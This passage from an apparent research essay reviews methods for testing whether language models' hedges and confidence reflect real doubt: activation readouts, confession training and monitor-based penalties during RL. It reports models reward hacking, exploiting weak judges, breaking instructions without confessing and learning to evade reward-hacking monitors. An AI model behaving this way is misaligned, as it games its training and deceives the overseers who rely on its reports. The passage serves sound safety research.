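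All six runs contained reward hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Hedging would also be harder to judge than the planted markers, because a developer may well want a medical model to hedge more but wouldn't want it to praise itself. If hedges became more common, the agent would need to know which answers were wrong to tell humility from habitual hedging. Outsiders also can't run this test on a released model, since only the developer is likely to have the logs.

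### Looking for doubt inside the model

Another comparison is between the doubt in a model's text and the doubt in its activations. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, built a readout of internal doubt that needs no answer key, repeated samples or additional training:

1. They collect words for doubt and certainty and sort them into four groups: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
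2. For each word, they find the direction in the model's intermediate activations that makes the word more likely to appear in later text.
3. Within each group, they subtract the average direction for certainty from the average direction for doubt, then adjust the four results so that they don't overlap.
4. They measure how closely the model's activations at each token line up with these directions.

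The result is a map of where each kind of doubt appears in the reasoning. A single score is then calculated by multiplying the alignment at the end of the reasoning by the average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In tests on three reasoning models and four benchmarks, this score outperformed established measures of uncertainty, even after correcting for response length, which matters because wrong answers tend to be longer. Pushing the activations along the doubt directions also made the models hesitate on simple questions, so the directions affect behaviour.

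A developer could use the map to look for hedges without internal doubt, or plain statements made despite it. But the directions come from words, so a model that is about to write "doubtful" out of habit may activate them as strongly as one with a reason to doubt. A fair test would take many responses containing the same stock hedge and check whether the readout still predicts which are wrong. Braun and colleagues also describe preliminary evidence that the same method, with different words, can help detect reward hacking. Like the attention probes used on chains of thought, the readout requires access to the model's activations, which users of closed models don't have.

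Moving activations from one response to another can test whether an internal signal affects the stated confidence, but any such swap may also disrupt the model. To control for this, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares swaps between high- and low-confidence responses with swaps between responses of similar confidence. If the first kind changes the stated confidence more, the extra change must come from the confidence of the response that supplied the activations.

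### Asking the model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report on its own behaviour. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a system message with instructions to write a separate report that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this "confession" for honesty. The score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a shortcut does not lower that reward.

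In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. It wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests that tempted the model to misbehave, it broke instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time. If this is a share of all responses, as the definition suggests, a higher share of violations went unreported. That share would be 8.8% if half the responses broke instructions and 44% if a tenth did. A model could report every violation by always confessing, so the rate of false confessions also matters. OpenAI attributes most errors of both kinds to confusion rather than deceit.

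In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story the judge will accept.

That explanation may not hold for humility. A model can report that it broke a word limit because both the limit and the text are in its context. To confess to a ritual hedge, it would have to detect that it was not really uncertain, and the answer-swap results give reason to doubt that models can do this reliably. The confession reward also gives credit for covering uncertainties, which a model might earn with a stock list. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and confessions expose a problem but do not prevent it.

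### Which test suits which marker

The best test for each marker changes whatever the marker is supposed to depend on or convey.

| Marker | Test | Result expected from a disposition | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Remove the hedges and see what information is lost | Answers that had hedges were wrong more often | Responses and an answer key |
| Refusal to answer | Make the model answer | It is wrong more often on questions it had declined | Control over the start of the reply and an answer key |
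| Confidence number | Swap a right answer for a plausible wrong one | Confidence falls | Control over the start of the reply |
| Reasoning text | Alter a decisive step, as in the True Thinking Score | The conclusion becomes less likely | Ability to edit the reasoning, ideally with token probabilities |

Repeating each test in a domain the model wasn't trained on makes it harder for the model to pass by relying on habits learned from the training questions. Measuring faithful calibration as well would show whether the model's hedges match its own certainty.

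### When the test becomes the reward

ADVICE shows that training a model to pass a test can change what a good result means. The divergence between confidence distributions was useful for diagnosis, but a model trained only to increase it could reduce the loss by giving wrong answers more confidence than right ones. Seo and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

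A policy can also learn to pass a detector while keeping the behaviour the detector is meant to catch. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding, medical chat and biography writing, and penalized responses that a monitor flagged as reward hacking. The monitors were LLM judges or classifiers that read the model's activations. Monitors that were highly accurate before training could still fail during it because the policy learned to exploit their errors. Simulated monitors that made random errors worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn.

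Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed reward hacking more, but they also increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. Better-designed monitors helped, and in the medical and biography tasks some of them reduced reward hacking to its level before training. None of the tasks rewarded humility, and the model wrote no chain of thought, so the results apply only indirectly to hedges and staged reasoning.

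A developer might train with a reward based on an answer key, such as the Brier score plus a point for correctness, and use answer swaps and transfer tests only for evaluation. Such a reward leaves fewer systematic errors to exploit than a judge's impression of humility does. Choosing the checkpoint with the best evaluation results still selects somewhat for doing well on those particular tests, so a final check should use questions that played no part in the choice.
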